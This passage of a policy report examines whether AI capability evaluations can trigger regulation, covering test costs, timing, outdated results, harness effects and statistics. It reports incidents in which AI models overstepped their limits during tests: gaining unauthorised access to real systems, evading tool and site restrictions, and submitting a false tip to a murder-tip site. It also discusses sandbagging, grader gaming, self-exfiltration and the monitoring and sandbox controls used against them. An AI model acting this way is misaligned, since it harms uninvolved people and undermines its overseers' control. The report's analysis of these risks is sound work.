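That last figure may be too high. In AISI's data, token use grows at most in proportion to the time a person would need, which suggests that a task lasting a working week would take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens. Breaking into one of AISI's simulated networks, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, took at least 30 million tokens. But a recent model used up to a billion tokens on an Epoch AI test of rebuilding existing programs, which would have taken an engineer weeks. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the suite of week-long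 tasks would cost $400,000. Both estimates are far above the cost of testing hour-long tasks.

Testers can't avoid the expense by stopping each run early, because that cuts off the longest tasks first. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow hacking tests were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

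Old tests also become useless as models improve. When nearly every model passes, testers need harder tasks, and fewer people are qualified to write them or set a human baseline. If a task would take a specialist a week, checking it by hand takes at least another week of a specialist's time.

But any fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheap, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, observes. A law that depended only on whether a model had a particular ability, such as writing a working exploit for a known flaw, would therefore become cheaper to apply over time. The cost keeps rising for a law that depends on whether a model is among the most capable in the world, or on how far its abilities extend.

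### Accidents during testing

Some tests can harm uninvolved people. To measure hacking ability accurately, evaluators often run a model without its usual safeguards and give it tasks that reward persistence in getting around obstacles.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents, first reported on 30 July, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because of a configuration error in an outside evaluator's test environment, although their instructions stated otherwise. In a separate AISI test that deliberately gave the model internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online.

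Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It built a monitor that blocks suspicious actions in real time and moved its riskiest tests to stronger *sandboxes* (isolated computing environments). It also asked outside evaluators to have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision before a test, and to check that each challenge can be solved, since agents faced with an impossible task tend to look for workarounds. It asked them to monitor the model continuously during the test.

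Finding past incidents also took a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed some runs that also had internet access. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January, which the company found only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage. At an assumed five cents per transcript, the review alone would have cost $460,000. This larger search found no further cases as serious as the first four.

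In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on American government websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching webpages. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

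In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia site about unsolved murders, suggesting that it might have information about one of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The police didn't learn of it until Anthropic told them in October, more than 11 weeks later. The model, a small one, was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, which isn't really a test for dangerous abilities.

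These episodes are a reason to test carefully, since a model that behaves this way in a test might also do so for a customer. They are also a reason to worry about a law that would make many more companies run hacking tests. Anthropic has a large security staff and still took months to notice some of these incidents, so a start-up with ten employees is unlikely to do better. Taking models offline reduces the danger, but testers then have to build realistic imitations of the websites and networks the models can no longer reach.

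### A rough budget for one frontier model

The table below adds up the cost of a demanding examination. It combines published prices with assumptions about the amount of work, at $200 an hour for experts and $300,000 a year for staff.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks, eight runs each | Published | $36,000 |
| PaperBench, eight runs | Published price per run | $76,000 |
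| Comparing agent set-ups | Published cost of one such comparison | $22,000 |
| Running 100 week-long tasks, eight attempts each | Assumed token use and price | $400,000 to $4 million |
| Writing those tasks, one expert-week each | Assumed | $800,000 |
| A human baseline | RE-Bench's 71 attempts at an assumed rate | $114,000 |
| Red-teaming for the four risks in the EU's code of practice | Assumed, five experts for two weeks per risk | $320,000 |
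| Sandboxes and monitoring | Assumed, two engineers for three months | $150,000 |
| Analysis and risk assessment | Assumed, ten staff for three months | $750,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2.7 million to $6.3 million** |

*Sovereign by necessity* cites estimates that put training programmes for the 2026 generation of frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If the trend Epoch AI identified continues, a single training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The examination costs between 0.9% and 2.1% of a $300 million training programme. A large laboratory trial with human participants could add one or two million dollars, but the total would still be a small fraction of the training cost.

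Frequent testing could be harder to afford for the smallest of the companies that state laws class as large. If a developer with $500 million in revenue paid for the whole programme four times a year, roughly the pace of evaluations in the Massachusetts proposal, it would spend $11 million to $25 million, or 2% to 5% of its revenue. It would actually pay less, because it could reuse the tasks and the human baseline. That is still a real expense, but a company of that size can afford it.

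Paying more doesn't immediately increase the number of virologists with the right experience, and several developers may want the same people in the same month. This shortage probably limits frontier developers more than the cost of evaluations does.

### Cheaper tests

Universal testing would be much easier to justify if a cheap automated test could clear harmless models, which looks possible for some abilities. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 555 tasks for agents using business software. Running all of them cost $4.77 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 81%, and $191 for Claude Opus 5, which scored 83%. These costs exclude the simulated users and the automated grader. However, the 13 highest-ranked models all scored between 76% and 84%, so this test wouldn't be much use for picking out the exceptional ones.

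Testers can often make question-and-answer benchmarks much shorter. A Hugging Face article describes a method that reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Researchers who reanalysed HELM, an older suite, found they could cut its computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten because each task is a long piece of work whose outcome varies from run to run. The best method in the article cuts their cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

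Shortened tests are also better suited to leaderboards than to law, because a leaderboard depends on the order of the models and a legal threshold depends on the score itself. If the threshold is 60% and the short version has an error of two percentage points, a developer whose model scores 59% on it can't be sure that it is exempt.

A tester can still save a lot of money by starting with easy tasks and stopping when the model fails them. A model that can't find a simple software flaw is unlikely to break into a company's network, so the tester doesn't need to buy a billion tokens to check whether it can. This works as long as testers seriously try to get the model to pass the easy tasks and those tasks cover the relevant skill, since a model built for virology might fail every hacking task and still be dangerous.

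Sharing tools and results would reduce costs further. AISI publishes many of its testing tools, including the Inspect software framework, which saves other testers from writing their own. Hugging Face complains that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately for nearly the same runs, then publish a single score that nobody else can build on. It recommends releasing detailed records in a common format, and says that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shortening tests combined. That seems too optimistic, since using a result twice saves at most half its cost, and Hugging Face's own method for shortening agent benchmarks saves at least that much. Testers could both share results and shorten tests. They would have to keep the most sensitive tasks private, because public answers can end up in training data and a detailed biology test may help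 an attacker.

A regulator could also let the developer of a slightly modified model rely on tests of the original. Thousands of small projects that adapt somebody else's model to a new language or writing style would then not need their own tests. The exemption should not cover models trained further on virology or hacking, because that training could add a dangerous ability the original lacked.

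### Small developers, regulators and outside researchers

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be "a death knell for many startups". Computing costs alone wouldn't ruin them, because small models are cheap to run and automated tests have become a plausible way to rule out dangerous capabilities in many of them. The argument is stronger for testing that needs people. If a university group spent $5,000 adapting an open model to answer microbiology questions, a two-week red-teaming exercise at $80,000 would cost 16 times as much. The group would probably drop the project or release the model without testing it.

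A legislature could exempt small developers by revenue or headcount, but the trigger would then no longer be based purely on capability, and a small company with a dangerous model would be exempt. The legislature could instead pay for the tests itself, which would be fairer to developers but would shift the burden to the regulator.

Under a capability trigger, the regulator would most need to check developers that report a low score or nothing, and that would leave it a great deal to check. Hugging Face's site had more than 2 million models in 2025. If only half a percent of them, or 10,000 models, raised enough doubt to justify a two-week exercise by experts, the exercises would cost $800 million. The same exercise for the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified above 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $2.6 million. For comparison, AISI says it is putting more than £15 million into grants for outside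 research. A well-funded institute could therefore examine a few dozen models closely each year, but not 10,000.

Cost also limits who can check the largest developers' results. Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, costs more than $150,000, which is more than most academic groups and journalists can afford. A law that requires developers to test their models can make them pay for an outside evaluation, as the Massachusetts proposal does, although that raises questions about the evaluator's independence. Under a capability trigger, where test results determine which developers the law covers, the regulator can't assign the cost in the same way, because it doesn't know who is covered until someone has paid for the test.

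## When in a model's life can the results be known?

A capability evaluation can only be run once a model exists. By then, the developer has already chosen the training data and stored the model on its servers, and staff may be using it. Evaluations therefore can't be the only trigger for duties that apply to those early stages. This delay matters much less when the law already covers a developer and requires it to test before release, although the results can go out of date within months.

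### Determination time

Bommasani and colleagues use the term "determination time" for the point at which a quantity can first be measured. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, but evaluation results are available only after development, and a model's effects on the public can be measured only after deployment.

Developers can prepare better if they learn early that a law will apply to them. Some duties are also hard to impose because they require action before anyone can determine whether the law applies.

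A company can often fix a lack of preparation. If it learns in October that it needs a red team, it can hire one and release the model in January. But removing virology papers from a finished model's training data requires training the model again.

### From plan to update

Suppose a company starts planning a model that will take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It knows its planned compute, its budget and the data it intends to collect, but it can only test its previous model. A law that restricts training data or requires notice before training has to apply at this stage.

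Pre-training runs from March to June. The developer can count operations as they accumulate, and it can save and test *checkpoints*, which are copies of the unfinished model. The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, become more valuable to a thief every week. Security duties have to be in force from the start, because a test in September is too late to prevent a theft in June.

In July and August the developer trains the model further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Test results start to resemble those of the finished product, but the model is still changing, so a July result may no longer hold in August. The developer should already know by this stage that it has to test, because it needs time to book outside experts and build secure test environments.

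In late August, staff begin using the model to write code and run experiments. A full evaluation is possible by then, but rules on monitoring and on which company systems the model can access must take effect before the first day of use.

The public release follows in October. Evaluations can be ready before then, and they are most useful at that point because the developer can still strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. No one can count users or collect reports of real incidents until the model is released. The developer also keeps adding tools and updates, so a duty to retest has to last as long as the model is in use.

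### Internal deployment

Laws that attach duties to release can miss months of internal use. California's statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so giving a model to the company's own staff doesn't count. Large developers do send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but they can choose "another reasonable schedule", according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. If staff start using a model the day after a summary is sent, the state may not learn about it for three months or more.

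The delay matters most for harm that doesn't require public access to the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes misuse by people from the risk that a model acts on aims its developer never intended. Testing after training can be early enough to prevent misuse if nobody steals the weights. It may be too late to prevent harm from unintended aims, because a model already in use inside the company could get past internal security and copy itself to an unmonitored server. People disagree about how likely that is, but a model with access to a company's code and computers warrants some precautions before testing is finished.

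Internal use also affects how soon the next model arrives. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. These estimates are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

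Outsiders usually can't tell how long a company used a model before releasing it, because staff can start using it without any announcement. To learn whether the typical period was two weeks or four months, a regulator would have to require developers to report the date of first internal use.

### How long testing takes

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what an outside tester has to do. The tester first arranges access, which for an unreleased model means setting up security controls and debugging unfamiliar software. The tester then tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to find the tools that suit it. In the main test, the model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all.

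Testing a model on a single set of tasks that METR has already written, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, typically takes at least one to two weeks. The runs should take about a day in theory, but the test software breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to look for runs in which the model cheated. A laboratory uplift study would take much longer.

The federal review allows 30 days, which would be enough for this kind of test and leave some time to investigate surprises. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, only 12 days passed between the announcement of its limited release and the news that it had been cleared for a broad one. An outside group that got access on the first of those days might have had just enough time to finish one METR-style evaluation.

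Outside testers also miss some models entirely. In May 2026 METR had no time-horizon results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warned that its limited capacity might lead it to skip some releases. If a statute's coverage had depended on METR's results, nobody would have known whether it applied to those three models. A law that requires testing can instead make the developer wait for the result or explain why it released the model without one.

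### Why results go out of date

A model can become more capable while its weights stay the same. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In the original test, the model exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. When a later project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Under a law with a 50% threshold, the model's classification would have changed from safe to dangerous between the two tests.

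A developer can also make last year's base model considerably more capable through post-training, for example on hacking problems, and release the result. If the weights are public, anyone else can do the same, and the developer may never hear about it. Using more computing when the model runs also improves performance, so a result obtained on a small computing budget becomes misleading as computing gets cheaper.

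New testing tools don't always change the results much. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that three models got very similar results on the same tasks in METR's old and new testing software. OpenAI's o3 went from 116 minutes to 119 on METR's main measure. Better tools probably raise scores most where the first tester's set-up was poor, as it seems to have been for GPT-4 Turbo.

### A worked example

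That main measure, the *time horizon*, makes it possible to estimate how quickly results age. It is the length of task, judged by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete half the time. If the best models' time horizon doubles every *d* days and tests take place every *n* days, it grows between tests by a factor of:

2^(n/d)

METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(120/131), or about 1.9, over the 120 days that the Massachusetts proposal allows between evaluations. A developer whose best model could do ten-hour tasks at one evaluation might have one that could do 19-hour tasks by the next.

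The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times. It also includes a 180-day interval because, under the Massachusetts Senate text, a company's evaluations don't have to begin until 180 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer. The last row assumes that progress is now twice as fast as the trend since 2024. This is only an illustration, because METR's estimate of a doubled pace concerns one company and doesn't measure time horizons directly.

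| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 120 days | Growth in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | Models since 2019 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 130.8 days | Models since 2023 | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |
| 88.6 days | Models since 2024 | 2.6 times | 4.1 times |
| 44.3 days | Assumed doubling of the pace since 2024 | 6.5 times | 17 times |

The public would have even older information, because the Massachusetts text gives an evaluator up to 30 days to publish its report after delivering it to the developer. The latest public result could therefore be 150 days old. With a doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would have grown 2.2-fold by then.

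The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A legislature can therefore use this evidence more confidently to set a testing interval than to set a legal threshold of, say, 20 hours.

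The meaning of a doubling is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. The formula should therefore work better for current models, whose horizons are measured in hours, than it would have for models from 2023.

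The more serious doubt is whether benchmark progress carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was widening. Test results may therefore go out of date more slowly for messy projects than the table suggests. Hacking may be more like the benchmark tasks, since an exploit either works or doesn't. None of these figures show how quickly a test of biological knowledge goes out of date.

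### Testing checkpoints during training

Testing a model partway through training gives an earlier warning, and a developer can do it without waiting for a law. But training continues during the evaluation, so the result applies to an earlier version of the model. If a developer tests a checkpoint halfway through a 12-week run and the evaluation takes two weeks, the run is two-thirds complete when the result arrives.

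A checkpoint is also hard to test well. It hasn't yet learned to follow instructions or use tools, so a low score may be a poor guide to the finished model's abilities. The developer can post-train a copy of the checkpoint and test that instead, at extra cost. Some abilities appear suddenly, as arithmetic did in early versions of GPT-3, so a test that finds no dangerous ability halfway through training can't rule out one appearing later.

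Checkpoint tests can help a developer decide whether to tighten security or pause a training run. They don't work as a trigger for regulation, because the law would first need another way to decide which runs must be tested.

### Safety margins

A developer can allow for growth between tests by strengthening safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. If the danger began at a time horizon of 40 hours and the horizon grew 1.9-fold between tests, the developer would have to act when the horizon reached about 21 hours, or about 16 hours at the faster growth rate since 2024.

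Barnett and Thiergart explain how such a margin works when no single scale measures how dangerous a model is. Testers look for precursor abilities, easier skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and the developer adds safeguards when it sees them. For example, finding a simple flaw in a single program might be a precursor to breaking into a company network. Early safety frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied on such margins.

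Testing for a precursor to a dangerous ability can fail in two ways. The gap between the two abilities may be smaller than testers assumed, so that a model crosses it between scheduled tests. More frequent tests would help with that. The two abilities may also appear together, perhaps because one improvement in training produced both, in which case even frequent testing would give no warning.

Measurements are also least reliable at the capability levels where a margin would now have to be set. METR warned in May 2026 that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. That set included 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for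 AI research were becoming harder to measure.

A wide margin also produces more false positives. These are tolerable when they lead to extra security at a company the law already covers. The same margin would be much harder to defend in a trigger that determines whom the law covers, because it would bring in many developers whose models posed no particular danger. A risk assessment can include a margin without changing any legal threshold. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 that also considered the risk from near-future models, so the evaluation's conclusion stays valid somewhat longer.

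### Repeat testing

Rearranging the formula gives the longest interval between tests that keeps growth within a chosen limit. Limiting growth to 1.5-fold would require testing every 77 days at the 131-day doubling time, or every 26 days if the doubling time fell to 44 days. If each evaluation lasted one to two weeks, testers on the 26-day schedule would spend about a quarter to half of their time on the same developer and have little time left to write harder tasks.

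Fixed intervals also fit poorly with release dates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. Both releases could fall between two evaluations 120 days apart. A better rule would require a test before each major release or large increase in internal access, with a maximum interval between tests to catch gradual improvements. The law would then have to define a major release, and developers would have a reason to call their upgrades minor, although the maximum interval would limit how much they could gain by doing so.

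Repeat testing is a good way to update old evaluation results once a developer is covered by a regulation. It helps little if coverage depends on a capability threshold, because somebody would have to keep retesting every model that had scored below it.

### Forecasting capabilities before training

Accurate forecasts would remove much of the timing problem, because a developer could learn in January what a model due in October was likely to do. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued that a first filter should use only quantities that are easy to measure early, which "at least currently" excluded capability evaluations. The forecasting record since then gives little reason to include them.

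The usual way to forecast a model's results is to fit a trend to past results and extend it. The broad pattern has held up fairly well, and METR found that growth during 2025 was consistent with the exponential trend it had published that March. But the forecast depends heavily on which past models the forecaster includes. The doubling time since 2019 implies 3.6-fold growth over a year, the one since 2023 implies 6.9-fold, and the one since 2024 implies 17-fold. That range is too wide to be much help to a developer predicting whether its next model will cross a legal threshold.

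Cotra, who now works at METR, made a careful forecast of this kind on 14 January 2026. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a best time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours to allow for faster recent progress, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March the estimate for Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. That judgment may have been too harsh, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A forecast for a model that doesn't exist yet will be even less certain than this estimate for an existing one.

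Forecasts of larger milestones have also been unstable. Lifland and colleagues try to predict when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, the one who expected this soonest gave it a 50% chance before 2029. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, they all forecast that it would probably happen in 2027. A company's legal status can't change every time somebody publishes a report, even though it is sensible to revise forecasts on new evidence.

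These methods are also the wrong kind of forecast for a trigger, because they estimate what the best model in the world will be able to do by a certain date, while a developer needs to know what its own next model will do. A legislature could instead cover any company whose previous model passed the threshold. That would give established developers plenty of notice, but it would miss a newcomer whose first model was dangerous. A forecast for a newcomer would have to rely largely on the planned training run, including its data, algorithms and above all compute. A law triggered by such a forecast would be using a compute threshold indirectly, with more room for developers to dispute the result.

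## What does a test result show about a model's capabilities?

When a model passes a test, testers know that it can do the task, but when it fails, they know only that they didn't get it to succeed. The reason may lie in their prompts, software or choice of tasks. A capability trigger would exempt models because they failed tests, though failures are weaker evidence than passes. Better testing makes failures more informative, but results from 2026 show that testing still needs much improvement. On one test, the same model scored 63% or almost 100%, depending largely on whether the test software let it keep its earlier reasoning.

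### Success and failure

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a success as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. A model that breaks into a practice network can do at least that much. They argue that no evaluation can supply an upper bound, because testers have no principled way of knowing whether they have brought out everything a model can do. Further training, better tools or a new kind of prompt may turn a failure into a success, as when GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory errors rose from 5% to 100%. *In-context learning*, in which a model picks up a skill from material in its prompt, may do the same. A model that narrowly fails each step of an attack might manage all of them once a user pastes in the right manual.

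They call this limit fundamental, meaning that more thorough testing can't remove it while testers judge models only by their behaviour. That is right if the goal is proof. But a failure after a serious attempt is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability. If *p* is the chance beforehand that the model has the ability, and *s* is the chance that the test would reveal it, the chance that the model has it despite failing is:

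p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain ability. If the model fails a test that would reveal the ability 80% of the time, their estimate falls to 8%, but if the test would reveal it only 30% of the time, the estimate falls only to 23%. A legal rule based on the result alone would treat both failures alike.

Testers can get some idea of *s* by trying their set-up on a model that others have already got to perform the task. The original set-up for GPT-4 Turbo would have done very badly on this check. The check works only for abilities that somebody has already found.

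Successes also need checking. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about a quarter of them right. Other models now grade much of the work in evaluations. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. These false positives are easier to correct than false negatives, because an expert can inspect the work a model produced but not the work it would have produced with better tools.

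### What testers have to assume

Testers can't ask a model to attack a real power grid. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe what they do instead: they list the ways a model could cause harm, design safer stand-in tasks, and try to get the model to perform those. Anyone who concludes from a failure that the model is safe has to assume three things:

- The testers considered every important route to harm. A model trained partly on genetic data, for instance, might notice a biological threat that no expert had thought to test for.
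- A model that fails the stand-in can't do the real task. If the stand-in for breaking into a company is writing an exploit, testers will miss a model that talks an employee into handing over a password.
- The testers came close enough to the model's best performance.

How close testers must get to a model's full capability depends on the threat. For deliberate misuse, they only need to get more out of the model than attackers could. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it, while the public gets a monitored service. Those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Testers can probably outdo amateurs either way, but it is hard to say whether they can outdo a government, because the best evidence of what governments can do is classified.

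The assumptions are much harder to defend for a model that acts on aims its developer never intended. Testers then have to find the model's true limit. The model might use abilities that no tester thought to bring out, or it might do badly on purpose (discussed in "Can test results be manipulated, and can outsiders check them?"). Fine-tuning can bring out skills for which people have training examples, such as exploiting known software flaws, but there are no examples of attacks that nobody has invented yet.

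*Declare and Justify* proposes that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions, along with seven more for any forecast about future models, and that outside experts review the justifications. Development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. According to the paper, many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, so a regulator who followed the proposal strictly would halt most frontier development. The publication requirement is sensible and adds little burden for a developer the law already covers. It is poorly suited to a capability trigger, because developers outside the law would have to file too.

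The 2024 papers left open whether elicitation would get easier. Barnett and Thiergart thought it might, as developers trained models to work as agents and those models relied less on specialised tools. The evidence since then is mixed. METR's old and new testing software gave nearly the same results for the same models, which supports Barnett and Thiergart's view, but results from a set of puzzle games pointed the other way.

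### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games from the non-profit ARC Prize. A model gets no instructions and has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a human baseline, not just on the share of games it completes.

Every such test needs a *harness*, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers. ARC Prize deliberately kept its official harness simple. It discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move from only a list of past moves and brief notes.

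OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept its reasoning between moves and had it summarise old material instead of losing it. The model also used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%. It said that low scores on public benchmarks had surprised it before, and that it had then discovered that the testers' harness was dropping the model's reasoning.

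ARC Prize then ran the comparison itself when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the score and cost at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

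| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

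All twelve scores in the table are for the same model. With the standard harness, the score varied by 45 percentage points depending on the effort setting, compared with three points with the provider's harness. Turning reasoning off gave twice the score of the low setting, which few testers would have guessed. A tester who tried only low effort on the standard harness would have spent $38,000 and measured a score of 17.5% for a model capable of 99.9%. The most expensive run, at almost $50,000, also had one of the lowest scores.

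The way a prompt is written can also affect a score, though the best-known figures are old. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) found that changes in formatting alone, such as spacing and punctuation, could change the accuracy of the small model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. Current models may not be as sensitive, but testers still have to check, because a single score doesn't show how much the prompt affected it.

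### Which score would a statute use?

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up and 100% on the one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. Solving puzzle games isn't dangerous, but if a statute covered every model that scored at least 80% on a test like this one, it would cover GPT-6.2 Astra only when the model was tested with the adapted set-up.

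ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about how to test models on ARC-AGI-3, and each has a point that a legislator would recognise. ARC Prize told The Decoder that its official scores use a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI replies, in effect, that no score measures the model alone, because every evaluation also measures choices about settings, harness and prompts, and that testers should use the settings customers use.

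OpenAI's argument is stronger for a law about harm. Attackers will use the product with its memory switched on, so a score measured with memory off understates what they can do. But the developer knows best how to build a harness for its own model, and a capability trigger would give it less reason to build a good one.

The standard harness is better for ranking models. On the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly tied at 99.9% and 100%, because the games include no harder tasks that could separate them. On the standard harness, the newer model leads by nearly eight points. Testing every model on the same harness would therefore suit the EU's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. A fixed threshold for a dangerous ability should instead be checked against the best score anyone can get with tools available to users.

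ARC Prize reports both scores, clearly labelled. It published both on the day GPT-6 Astra came out, while OpenAI promoted the higher one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A developer that is already covered could also report both to its regulator, but a trigger for coverage has to be based on one of them.

### Chance

Models often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a string of failures may just be bad luck. If a model's chance of success on each attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which gives:

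1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a 3% success rate is high if an attacker can fail without consequence and try again. At that rate, somebody who makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 10%, testers would need to see about 2,800 attempts fail in a row. If each attempt at a week-long task uses 100 million tokens at $5 per million, testing that one task would cost $1.4 million.

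Scores near a pass mark are just as uncertain. A model that would correctly answer 47% of all possible questions of some kind has about a 31% chance of reaching a 50% threshold on a sample of 100. The chance falls to 12% with 400 questions and 3% with 1,000. Similarly, a model whose true score is 53% has a 24% chance of falling short of the threshold on 100 questions. If its developer could try three fresh sets of 100 questions and submit the lowest score, that chance would rise to 56%. A statute that sets a threshold score therefore also has to specify which run counts.

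These calculations overstate the precision of a test result because they treat every question as independent. Benchmarks often include several questions about the same procedure or piece of software, and a model tends to get them all right or all wrong. If 100 questions came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 33 independent questions. The margin of error would grow from about 10 percentage points either way to about 17.

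More questions also can't fix a bad set-up. If a harness discards a model's reasoning, a thousand attempts will give a precise estimate of how well the model performs with that handicap.

### Faults in the test

Some errors come from the benchmark itself. In October 2026, Epoch AI published the results of its review of eight benchmarks. It rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because there was too little information about them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The sample is small, and Epoch AI may have picked benchmarks it had doubts about. Still, a legislator who chose a benchmark by reputation could easily write a faulty one into law.

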